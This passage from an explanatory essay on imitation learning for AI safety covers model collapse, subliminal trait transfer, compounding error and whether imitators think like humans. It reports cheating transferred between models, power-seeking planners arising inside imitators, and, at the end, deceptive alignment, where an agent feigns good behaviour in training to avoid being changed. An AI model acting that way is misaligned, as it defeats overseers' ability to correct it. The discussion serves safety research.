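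Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each successor on its predecessor's output. The later models got worse at predicting the original articles and began to produce text that the first model would never have written. But when the researchers mixed in 10% of the original data at each generation, performance fell only slightly.

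### Whether new data replace the old

Those calculations assume that each generation's data replace all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories, and each model wrote new stories to train the next. Error rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to them.

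They explained the difference with a simple linear model. If data are replaced, every generation adds the same amount of new error, and the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, generation $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the training set, so its noise adds an error proportional to $1/i^2$. The sum $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$ never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded however many generations follow.

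Accumulation doesn't preserve everything. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of faces, the later models still varied major features such as gender but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data also does worse than one trained only on real data.

Much of the remaining dispute is about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of which conflict, so two teams could look at the same graph and disagree about whether a model had collapsed. They argue that the worst forecasts assume developers delete all real data after each generation, which no leading developer does, but they regard the loss of rare behavior as a real threat. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive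 Learning?* (2026) concludes that the source of the synthetic data matters more than its presence. A model can train entirely on AI output without collapsing if the output comes from a model with a stable source of its own.

For base models, accumulation seems the better assumption, since the old web is still in the archives. It fits the email assistant less well, because a company that retrains its assistant every year on the last twelve months of mail, and deletes older mail for privacy, is replacing its data. The more current a reference has to be, the closer its developer comes to replacing data, which is the bad case.

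Even when data accumulates, people's share of it falls. After ten generations of equal size, the original human record makes up a tenth of the total. If people make the phone call once in 1,000 messages and the models never do, the call appears once in 10,000 messages.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A company might accept some AI-written demonstrations after checking that each one is harmless. *Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is a reason to doubt that this check is enough. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" from the same base model on the rest. The student never sees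 the instruction, but it often names the owl as its favorite animal.

One explanation is that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it chooses. The student can predict those numbers better by learning the same shift. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this by showing that such a shift helps a model predict text from its own family more reliably than text from another family. That would explain why transfer between different base models is weak.

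In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) thought the effect was fragile. LoRA saves computing resources by restricting how a model's weights can change during fine-tuning, and they found no transfer when they trained all the weights freely. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals when the test began with the same standing instructions as its training, but in only 13% without any standing instructions.

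Feng and colleagues dispute part of this. After tuning the learning rate for each setup, they found that tighter restrictions produced more transfer. When students were trained on the same number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, the unrestricted student named the cat 3% of the time and the most restricted student named it 87% of the time. Training all the weights also transferred the trait, but it needed far more data. In a related experiment with pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a stronger penalty for departing from the reference model increased the transfer of a hidden bias. Keeping a student close to its starting point therefore does not protect against this problem and may make it worse.

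A teacher model can pass on more serious traits than a taste for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat at a computer chess task and trained students on its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. However, those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which scraped web pages don't include. In another experiment, which used only ordinary text, the researchers trained a teacher to count letters. A student trained on that teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters.

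The risk of traits passing from one model to another through generated text looks fairly small on the open web, which mixes text from many models and writers. It is larger when a company has one version of its assistant write demonstrations for the next, because both usually come from the same base model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that detected and blocked such transfer in its own tests. A simpler precaution is to have a model from another family write the demonstrations, although traits can still pass between families when the text contains subtle traces of them.

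### What happens to the standard

Contamination can ruin a reference standard without making any model worse. Let $\rho$ be the human policy, $m$ the policy of earlier models, and $c$ the share of the record that comes from those models. The reference that a developer actually uses is

$$\rho'=(1-c)\,\rho+c\,m.$$

The reference's total variation distance from the human policy is at most $c$, so common behavior may hardly change, but the probability of rare behavior can still rise by a large factor. Suppose people leak the salary file on one day in a billion and earlier models leak it on one day in a thousand. With $c=0.24$, the reference leaks it on about 0.024% of days, or 240,000 times as often as people do. A likelihood-ratio cap of 2 then allows leaks on up to about 0.048% of days. The bound proved for the cap still holds, but a developer who calculated the risk from the human rate will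 greatly underestimate it. The cap also no longer forbids an action that people never take if an earlier model sometimes took it.

Tests of indistinguishability get easier to pass. If a new model behaves like the earlier ones, then for any distinguisher $D$

$$\Pr_m[D=1]-\Pr_{\rho'}[D=1]=(1-c)\big(\Pr_m[D=1]-\Pr_\rho[D=1]\big).$$

A distinguisher with an advantage of 0.8 against real human transcripts has an advantage of only 0.4 when half of the "human" transcripts came from models. If all of them did, the advantage is zero and the AI passes, even though its behavior is no more human than before.

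The argument for copying humans relies on a long record of what humans do. Cohen and Hutter's case for the safety of imitation, for example, starts from the fact that no human has ever taken over the world. Imitating the AI-written part of the record needs a separate safety argument, even though a contaminated reference might behave better than a purely human one. Earlier models are more polite than many people, and the synthetic documents in the last section improved conduct considerably.

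### Ways to keep a human record

Text archived before 2022 is the cleanest large source. Visokay and colleagues ran a commercial detector on 20,100 such pages, and it flagged two. The relevant date is the one the archive recorded, since a website can put any date on a page. But a reference built from an archive that ends in 2021 becomes more outdated over time, because it has no examples of people dealing with AI-written scams or with software released since then.

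Filtering out AI text with a detector helps less than the detector's accuracy suggests. If 32.8% of English pages contain AI text, and a filter catches 73% of those pages while wrongly discarding 4.5% of the human ones, about 12% of the remaining pages still contain AI text. For pages in other languages, the share would fall from 17% to about 12% at best. The filter also skews which human writers remain, because it discards pages by those who write most like AI.

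Single documents are even harder to judge. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and the matter was unresolved when Visokay and colleagues wrote. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the research on collapse offers no way to tell whether an unlabeled collection of text is contaminated.

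A watermark is a slight statistical bias in a model's choice of words that software with the right key can detect later. Developers have to choose to add it, anyone can run a downloadable model without it, and rewriting the text weakens it, so a missing watermark is poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

**Provenance records** state who produced a document, when, and with what tools. They are easy to make at the time and nearly impossible to reconstruct afterward. The email program already records whether the user or the assistant deleted a message, so the company can leave the assistant's actions out of the next training set, which would have prevented the jump from 1% to 3%. Work that people and AI produce together is harder to label. In one set of 258 essays and scientific texts written this way, the models had produced a median of 77% of the tokens. When a user presses "send" on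 a draft, a log can record the click but not whether she read the draft.

A company can collect fresh demonstrations by paying people to do the job under observation, with no AI available. This gives the strongest evidence of human authorship, but each example is expensive, and the demonstrators may still have habits they picked up from chatbots. The company must also decide whether the standard refers to a human working alone or one with an AI helper. If everyone in the office now drafts mail with an AI, a recording of someone working without one doesn't show how the job is currently done. If the standard allows the user an AI helper, as Christiano's did, her AI-drafted mail is a legitimate reference as long as she really decides what to send. In that case, the company needs to record her decisions more carefully than her prose.

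## Training an imitator and bounding its compounding errors

Suppose the company now has a year of the user's own decisions, with the assistant's actions removed. For behavior cloning, the company chooses a family of policies, normally a neural network with adjustable weights, and adjusts the weights until the network gives high probability to the action she took in each situation (the mail so far). The usual measure of fit is the *log-loss*,

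$$\sum_{\text{days}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{1}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $T$ is the horizon and $a_t$ is what she did in situation $s_t$. Training stops when the loss on some held-out days stops falling. Base models learn from web text with the same loss.

The network is trained only on situations that the user got into. Once it runs the inbox, its own actions affect what arrives next. If it accepts a meeting for the wrong Thursday, it may have to deal with an annoyed supplier and a double-booked room the next morning, and the user's record may contain nothing similar. The imitator is then more likely to make another mistake, which leads to even less familiar situations, a problem called *compounding error*.

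### How a small error rate can ruin a long task

Let $e$ be the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator's action at any one step, in the situations that the demonstrator reaches. Assume the worst about what follows, so that the imitator never recovers from its first mistake and loses that step and every later one. The chance that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1-(1-e)^t$, which is at most $et$. Adding up over the task gives

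$$\text{expected steps lost}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-e)^t\big]\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}et=\frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With $e=0.001$ and $T=1{,}000$, the bound is about 500 steps and the exact sum is about 368. So an imitator that is right 99.9% of the time can lose more than a third of the task. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the imitator would lose one step.

Ross and Bagnell showed the general result in 2010, according to Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). The loss is at most of order $eT^2$ when the demonstrator is deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation. A similar bound covers demonstrators who act partly at random, with the total variation distance at each step in place of $e$.

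This bound assumes a given error rate, so it doesn't settle whether a better learning algorithm could avoid the problem. On the example that Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth, behavior cloning makes no mistakes after a single demonstration. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore built harder examples, in which the imitator is likely to reach situations that the demonstrations missed. They proved that with $S$ possible situations and $N$ demonstrations, every algorithm can lose on the order of $ST^2/N$, even one that can query the demonstrator while learning. Knowing exactly how the environment responds to each action reduces the growth to at most $T^{3/2}$.

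### DAgger and recoverable mistakes

The best-known remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. As Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, it trains the imitator on situations that the imitator itself gets into:

1. Train a first imitator on the demonstrations.
2. Run the task again. At each step the demonstrator acts with probability $\beta$, and the imitator acts otherwise. $\beta$ falls toward zero over successive rounds.
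3. In every situation that comes up, record what the demonstrator would do there, whoever actually acted.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

When the assistant double-books the room, the user now records that she would phone the supplier and apologize. The next version of the assistant then has an example of how to recover from a double booking.

How much this helps depends on whether mistakes can be fixed. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then letting the demonstrator finish the task. The *recoverability* parameter is the most that one wrong action can cost if she takes over immediately afterward:

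$$\mu=\max_{s,a}\big[Q(s,\text{her action})-Q(s,a)\big].$$

The imitator's total shortfall is the sum of these one-step losses over the situations it visits. If it makes $eT$ mistakes on average and each adds at most $\mu$, the shortfall is at most $\mu eT$. With $e=0.001$, $T=1{,}000$ and $\mu=5$, the bound is 5 steps instead of 368. But $e$ is now the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches, which DAgger includes in its training data, unlike behavior cloning.

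A meeting on the wrong day is recoverable, while a salary file sent to a supplier is not. Since $\mu$ is a maximum, one such action is enough to make it large, and if $\mu$ is close to $T$ the bound is quadratic again. DAgger also requires the imitator to make its mistakes somewhere, either in a simulator or on real suppliers, with the demonstrator available to comment on all of them. (A later section covers imitators that ask for help only when they are unsure.)

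### When the quadratic penalty disappears

For more than a decade, researchers took the quadratic penalty as a reason to avoid plain behavior cloning for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the penalty largely disappears under assumptions that are fairly standard in the field. Suppose training minimizes the log-loss over a family of $|\Pi|$ policies, using $n$ demonstrations of the whole task. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

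$$\text{shortfall}\ \le\ \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward that a task can give. The horizon doesn't appear in the formula.

The proof counts tasks in which the imitator and a deterministic demonstrator disagree at least once, rather than individual mistaken steps. The two take the same actions until their first disagreement, so the chance of at least one disagreement in a task is the same whichever of them is in control. The imitator can lose at most $R$ in a task where they disagree. The older argument bounded the error rate per step and multiplied it by $T$ to cover the whole task. Log-loss training limits the chance of any disagreement directly, because it fits the distribution of whole demonstrations.

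This is consistent with the 368 steps. An imitator that errs independently on 0.1% of steps makes a mistake in 63% of thousand-step tasks. Given enough demonstrations, the theorem rules out such an imitator, so the trained imitator's mistakes must be either rarer than that or concentrated in a few tasks.

Each assumption matters, and the email assistant doesn't clearly meet all of them:

| Assumption | The email assistant |
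|---|---|
| Realizability: some policy in the family matches the demonstrator exactly | Fails if she decides partly from phone calls that the network can't hear |
| Shared parameters: the same weights choose the action at every step | Holds for a language model |
| Total reward between 0 and $R$ | If each message can earn 1 point, $R=T$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon |
| A deterministic demonstrator | Fails if she sometimes accepts a request and sometimes leaves an identical one |
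| Independent demonstrations of the same task | Fails if her suppliers or duties changed during the year |

If every step has its own separate weights, there is more to learn in a longer task and the quadratic growth returns, though DAgger can still help. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed grows as $T^2$ when every step carries a reward. The growth is linear again if no single action can change the expected outcome much in either direction.

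When realizability fails, the bound depends on how far the best available policy is from the demonstrator. If we know only their average rate of disagreement per step, the bound again includes a factor of $T$. It avoids this factor only under a stricter condition, that the chi-squared divergence between their behavior over the whole task is small.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these assumptions, no method that queries the demonstrator can do better for every family of policies. Querying can still help in particular cases, such as a two-step task they describe in which the demonstrator's first action is very hard to predict but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. Behavior cloning has to learn the first action, while DAgger can learn just the correction.

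Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate other networks with the same architecture, so that realizability held. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that a perfect run earned about 1 at any length. The shortfall hardly changed with the horizon in a simulated walking task and got slightly smaller in the Atari game *BeamRider*. It rose with the horizon in a task that required closing brackets in the correct order, and rose slightly in a simple driving task. Foster and colleagues think the longer versions of these last two tasks required more complicated policies, and the demonstrators' network weights did get larger with length. This explanation is plausible, but weight size is only a rough proxy for how hard a policy is to learn.

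### Steering wheels and other continuous actions

The results so far count an action as either right or wrong, which works for accepting, leaving or deleting a message but not for choosing a steering angle. An imitator almost never picks exactly the demonstrator's number. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the average error shrinks as $1/n$ but the imitator misses the exact value every time, so $e$ is 1 and the earlier bounds are useless.

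They then proved that small errors can grow exponentially, even in systems that look very forgiving. In their examples the environment is *stable*, meaning that the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially, with or without the demonstrator at the controls. The demonstrator is deterministic and her actions change smoothly with the situation. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the error that a good learner can achieve on the demonstrations. Any algorithm that returns a smooth, deterministic imitator can still suffer an error, when it runs the task, of order

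$$1.05^{\,T}\,\varepsilon_n,$$

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is. Over 100 steps this multiplies the error by about 130, and over 200 steps by about 17,000. Adding the same random noise in every situation doesn't help.

The proof uses two possible worlds with identical demonstrations. The system's state has two coordinates, and the demonstrator keeps the first at zero, so the demonstrations never show how she would correct an error in it. Copying her response to the second coordinate happens to cancel an interaction that had kept the first one stable. With one choice of constants, each step then multiplies an error in the first coordinate by $1.5+a$ in one world and by $-0.875+a$ in the other, where $a$ is the strength of the imitator's own correction. These multipliers always differ by 2.375, so in at least one world the multiplier's size is at least 1.1875 and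 the error grows. The demonstrations don't show which world the imitator is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it wouldn't match the demonstrations.

This argument doesn't apply to two techniques that are popular in robotics. One is *action chunking*, in which the robot plans several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the results. During that time, its own faulty corrections can't amplify an error, and the system's natural stability shrinks the error.

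A *diffusion policy* starts from random noise and refines it into an action, so it can give different actions in the same situation. In the example above, an imitator could choose between $a=-1.5$ and $a=0.875$ by coin toss at each step. In either world, one of these choices removes the error and the other multiplies its size by 2.375. After ten steps, the chance that any error remains is about one in a thousand, but it would then be about 5,700 times its original size. Randomness doesn't fully remove the problem, since Simchowitz and colleagues proved a weaker lower bound for a broad class of smooth random policies, whose error in use shrinks more slowly with extra data than their error on the demonstrations.

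In a simulation of a system of this type, an ordinary behavior clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its performance in use got worse. Diffusion policies did better than the clone, and chunking improved them further, but random actions outperformed every learned policy.

In an unstable environment, such as a pole balanced on end, the error can grow as $2^T$ under any algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations, including chunking and diffusion. The remaining option is to change the demonstrations. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that chunking prevents exponential growth in stable systems, and that adding small random nudges while the demonstrator works prevents it in unstable ones. The nudges push her slightly off course, so the record shows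 how she gets back. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't require her to comment on an imitator's mistakes.

### Robots that forget what they were doing

Chunking may help real robots mostly for another reason. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, point out that most robot imitators act on only the last one or two camera frames, while a human demonstrator remembers what she has been doing. If she pauses before picking up a table leg, the imitator learns to pause but has no record of how long it has been waiting. Their robots often hovered over the leg, repeatedly lined up with it, and never picked it up. A long chunk commits the robot to finishing the movement.

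They tested this in four simulated tasks by varying how many actions the robot carried out before looking again. With data from human demonstrators, an intermediate number worked best. With data from demonstrators that acted only on what the robot could see, the best number was 1 or close to it in every task. They then added pauses and hidden plans to a scripted demonstrator in a table-assembly task, and longer sequences of actions again had an advantage.

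Compounding error had a smaller effect. With only 100 demonstrations, even the robot that copied a memoryless demonstrator did best with chunks of four actions, but this advantage largely disappeared with 200 or more. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, each adding 40 corrections, shifted the best chunk length slightly for that robot and not noticeably for the one that copied the other demonstrator.

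On two real tasks, longer memory allowed the robots to react faster and succeed more often:

| Frames the robot sees | Actions before looking again | Tipping out a single pill | Sliding a paper slip into a small bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the true success rate behind the 90% could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The pattern is more convincing because it also appears in the simulations. However, Zhang and colleagues found that chunking helped even when the demonstrator had no memory and saw the same observations as the robot. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a small training set, or a demonstrator who succeeded only about 70% of the time, could explain that result.

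An email assistant can fail in the same way. If it sees only the latest message, it may ask a supplier for the invoice number every morning, because the user often asks for one and the assistant can't see that it has already asked. Giving it a longer message history would fix this, but more demonstrations of the same type probably wouldn't.

### Language-model agents and imperfect teachers

Developers often get better results by training a language model on its own attempts, even though the favorable theorem might seem to apply to language models, which choose among discrete tokens and use the same weights for every token. The usual method is *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes a response and a teacher model gives its probabilities for each token of that response. Training then reduces the KL divergence from the student to the teacher in situations the student reaches.

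Li and colleagues compared this with behavior cloning and DAgger on long programming tasks. Their students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. In the DAgger version, student and teacher took turns at random within each task, and the teacher's share fell over time. All three methods trained on the same collection of tasks. The researchers then tested the students on 466 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified:

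| Training | 4B student solved | 8B student solved |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Behavior cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

With 466 problems, the standard error of a difference between two of these rates is nearly 3 percentage points if we treat the runs as independent. DAgger's lead over distillation is therefore only suggestive at each size, but it is more persuasive because it appears at both. Li and colleagues think distillation works poorly early on because a weak student soon gets stuck, and the teacher then has to score hopeless situations.

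On histories that the 4B student had produced, the average KL divergence per token between student and teacher fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 under behavior cloning, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The rise under behavior cloning is expected under compounding error, since further training on the teacher's histories had stopped helping on the student's own.

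Another explanation for the gap between theory and practice is that real demonstrators slip. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume that at each step the demonstrator follows a good policy with probability $1-\eta$ and some noise policy otherwise. In the worst case, the number of recorded demonstrations an imitator needs to match the good policy grows in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps in the task. If the demonstrator slips on 1% of steps, this factor is 1.7 for a task of 50 steps and about 23,000 for one of 1,000. A recording shows good conduct late in a task only if no earlier slip has led to a different situation, and long recordings without a slip are rare. If the imitator can reach those late situations itself and ask what to do there, the number of attempts it needs grows at most with $T^2$.

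In a toy test of this, a model added 31 numbers step by step and reported the remainder after division by 7. When the teacher made no errors, most methods worked, and behavior cloning learned fastest. In a second version, the teacher had a 20% chance of an error at each token, and everything it wrote after its first error was random. Behavior cloning and standard on-policy distillation then learned nothing in over a million interactions, while a modified distillation method reached perfect accuracy. The main change was that the student always wrote its most likely token during training instead of sampling, so its own stray tokens derailed fewer attempts.

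The same change helped with school mathematics problems. When the teacher sampled so randomly that it solved none of them, only one version of the modified method could still train a student to solve some.

If the reference standard is the user as she really behaves, her slips are part of the target, and copying a record of her behavior is the right approach. If the standard is the user on a good day, or Britain's careful and competent driver, learning it from records that contain slips can get exponentially harder as tasks get longer. Training also requires some way to distinguish slips from choices. Sriraman and colleagues assume either that the noise behind the slips is known, or that the good policy is deterministic and the slips are spread thinly over many actions.

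### What a bound on average loss guarantees

The imitator never sees a reward in any of these theorems, so the guarantees hold for every reward within the stated range. We can choose a reward of 1 for a day on which nothing unacceptable happens and 0 for any other day. The bound from Foster and colleagues then becomes

$$\Pr_{\text{imitator}}(\text{unacceptable day})\ \le\ \Pr_{\text{demonstrator}}(\text{unacceptable day})+\frac{8\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

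Like the indistinguishability bound, this covers events nobody thought of before training, provided the day's record is enough to recognize them.

The guarantee is relative to the demonstrator, so it still allows her faults. It also assumes that the imitator meets the same mix of tasks as she did and that the world responds to both in the same way. A new type of scam breaks the first assumption, and suppliers might break the second if they notice that a machine is answering and push harder for discounts.

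Like the limit on a distinguisher's advantage, the guarantee is weak for rare disasters. With a family of a million policies and 95% confidence, the extra term is about $140/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded days. It takes 14,000 days to reduce this term to 1 percentage point and 140 billion to reduce it to one in a billion. These numbers are optimistic, because a real network can represent far more than a million policies.

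With continuous actions, the guarantees cover only costs that change gradually. A car that stays within 20 centimeters of the demonstrator's path has a small imitation error, but it can still hit a cyclist whom the demonstrator would have passed safely.

### Testing for compounding by varying the horizon

Since the theorems disagree about how errors grow, a developer should measure it. The test is to run the imitator and the demonstrator on the same kind of task at several lengths and compare their total losses. The table shows what to expect from an imitator that errs on 0.1% of steps:

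| Steps in the task | Steps lost if it never recovers | Steps lost if each mistake costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 1 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 50 |

If doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the loss, errors are compounding quadratically. If it doubles the loss, the imitator is recovering from its errors. If each additional hundred steps multiplies the loss by the same factor, the growth is exponential. The comparison has to use total losses, because a score scaled to the length of the task, like the one in the walking experiment, stays flat when the total grows linearly. It also has to use tasks short enough that the loss is not yet close to its maximum. Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the loss in the middle column grows only 24-fold for a tenfold increase in length, because it is already approaching that maximum.

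Longer tasks can also simply be harder, as with the brackets. To check for this, the developer can give the imitator histories that the demonstrator produced and measure its error rate early and late in the task. If that rate stays steady but climbs when the imitator works from its own histories, its mistakes are compounding. If it climbs in both cases, the later steps are harder. If the errors go away when the imitator is given a longer history, it was missing information, like the robot hovering over the table leg.

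Short tests must be run many times to reveal this imitator's mistakes. Over 100 steps, it makes a mistake in only about one run in ten, so there is a 14% chance that 20 runs will contain no mistakes.

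## Checking whether the imitator works the way humans do

An email assistant can match its user on every test message but for different reasons. Suppose she never sends the salary file to a supplier because she knows that salaries are private. The assistant may have learned that too, or it may have learned only that she never attaches spreadsheets to mail leaving the company. Both rules fit all of her recorded emails. But if a supplier asks for the salary figures to be typed into a message, an assistant that learned the first rule refuses, and one that learned the second sends them.

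An assessor who knew which rule the assistant had learned could predict that leak before a supplier asked. Finding out which rule it learned is difficult because the assistant behaves the same way on the recorded days under either one.

### A machine that only looks things up

The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. Programmers write down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible, and store them in a machine. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

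Nobody could build the machine. Even if there were only 1,000 kinds of incoming email, a day of fifty messages could go in $1{,}000^{50}=10^{150}$ ways, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. But Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle, because he was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly.

The machine's lack of intelligence isn't a safety problem during the hour, because its table covers everything the judge could type. After that the table has no entries, and the machine's earlier answers don't indicate what it will do. A real imitator almost immediately meets situations its training data don't cover, because the data include only a tiny fraction of possible days. It has to handle them with some general method, and the data don't fully determine which one.

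### Predicting a person and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks the imitator is unlikely to work the way humans do. He points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that developers train language models to predict text, which can be much harder than writing it. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" may have picked two primes and multiplied them, but a model that has seen only "8,633 =" has to find the factors. Similarly, a scientist writes down the result of an experiment, but the model has to guess it without doing the experiment.

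Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes and reproduce them on stage. Predicting them correctly doesn't make her as error-prone as you are. He concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do, because their training task is different from being a human, and harder.

Several commenters objected to the last step. They argued that a harder task doesn't have to produce a different kind of thinking, and that there is no limit to how well one can do at being a person either, since smarter people do better at it. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, in which prediction training keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. That seems right, and it means that an imitator of people may have more than human abilities. It is much weaker evidence that the imitator is dangerous, because a perfect predictor that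 acts by sampling from its own predictions behaves exactly as people do, mistakes included, however capable it is internally. The extra ability matters if it is used in some other way.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejects the contrast between humans and next-token predictors. It argues that at the level where a language model is a predictor of tokens, a person is a predictor of what their senses will report next. On that view, the training task doesn't settle how either of them thinks.

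Zack Davis replied to the actress comparison in a play, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024). Its pessimist, Doomimir, says that predicting nice behavior doesn't make an AI nice, just as predicting the conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk. Simplicia, the optimist, objects that the same reasoning would imply that a network can predict the answers to arithmetic problems without doing arithmetic. She also says she doesn't care whether the actress is really drunk, as long as the actress stays in character.

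Simplicia's example is a small network trained on clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after 12. One type arranges the numbers in a circle and in effect counts forward around the dial. Another type finds the point midway between the two numbers. On a clock face, 2 + 4 and 8 + 10 both come to 6, and their midpoints lie on the same line across the dial, the one from 3 to 9, so the network can get the answer from the line. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is the center, where all the lines meet. The network therefore learns a second circle on which those pairs are close together. Both types train on only some of the possible problems and solve the others correctly.

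Simplicia takes this to show that training data can specify the behavior people want, even though a huge number of wrong rules would also fit the examples. It also clearly shows that two different processes can produce the same outputs. Knowing which process a network uses helps with testing, because someone who knew that it worked with midpoints would test opposite numbers first.

Simplicia admits that training can also teach the wrong rule. She cites a game-playing agent that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level, and still ran to the right when researchers put the coin somewhere else. She adds that moving the coin in a couple of percent of training games is enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether she could have named the problem *beforehand*, as she would need to with a powerful AI. He also warns that a con man who repays $5 may only be hoping for a bigger loan.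 The scene ends before he can give his evidence that "goodness" won't generalize as arithmetic does.

The actress comparison doesn't establish that imitation fails as a safety strategy. Simplicia has real examples of networks that learned the intended rule, such as the one for clock arithmetic. But every clock arithmetic problem has a single correct answer, which isn't true of the decisions involved in handling an inbox.

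### Could an imitator contain a planner with its own goals?

An imitator with abilities beyond those of the humans it imitates is mainly a worry if it also has goals of its own. Cohen and Hutter mainly argue that an AI takeover would be a terrible imitation of any human, but they also answer six arguments that a goal-seeking part could arise inside an imitator and take control.

David Krueger made one of these arguments in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People's decisions come partly from planning, so a network that imitates them well will probably learn to plan, though not exactly as humans do. The person it imitates might plan only a few weeks ahead and stop when a result is good enough. The network might learn to plan without those limits, because unlimited planning is simpler to describe, and an unlimited planner has reasons to seek power. Krueger added that small errors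 in imitation might be harmless and that developers might be able to restrict the network to rule out planning. He was quite uncertain how much the problem mattered.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to explain all of a user's recorded behavior. No user has ever seized control of the world to make sure a meeting happened, so the hypothesis that a user plans without limits predicts her behavior badly.

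A rough calculation shows how quickly data could settle this. Suppose the unlimited explanation takes 20 fewer bits to describe, so that a learner with a preference for simplicity starts out finding it $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as plausible. Suppose also that the human explanation gives each action she took a probability just 1% higher. It catches up after $n$ messages, where

$$1.01^n=2^{20},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{20\ln 2}{\ln 1.01}\approx 1{,}400.$$

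That is 28 days of mail at fifty messages a day. But if both explanations predict the same action in every recorded situation, more mail of the same kind won't show which is right. Krueger has also suggested that a network might learn to plan in general before it learns the human limits on planning, which would leave a dangerous period during training. Cohen and Hutter seem to have the stronger case where the record is rich. Their reply, like their main argument, is weaker where people behaved modestly only because they had no opportunity to do otherwise.

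#### An agent that waits

Evan Hubinger and four coauthors described *deceptive alignment* in 2019, and Cohen and Hutter restate it for imitators. In their version, the network might contain an agent that has its own goal and understands that it is in training. The agent predicts human actions well so that training won't change it, then pursues its goal after release. During training, it is indistinguishable from an honest imitator.

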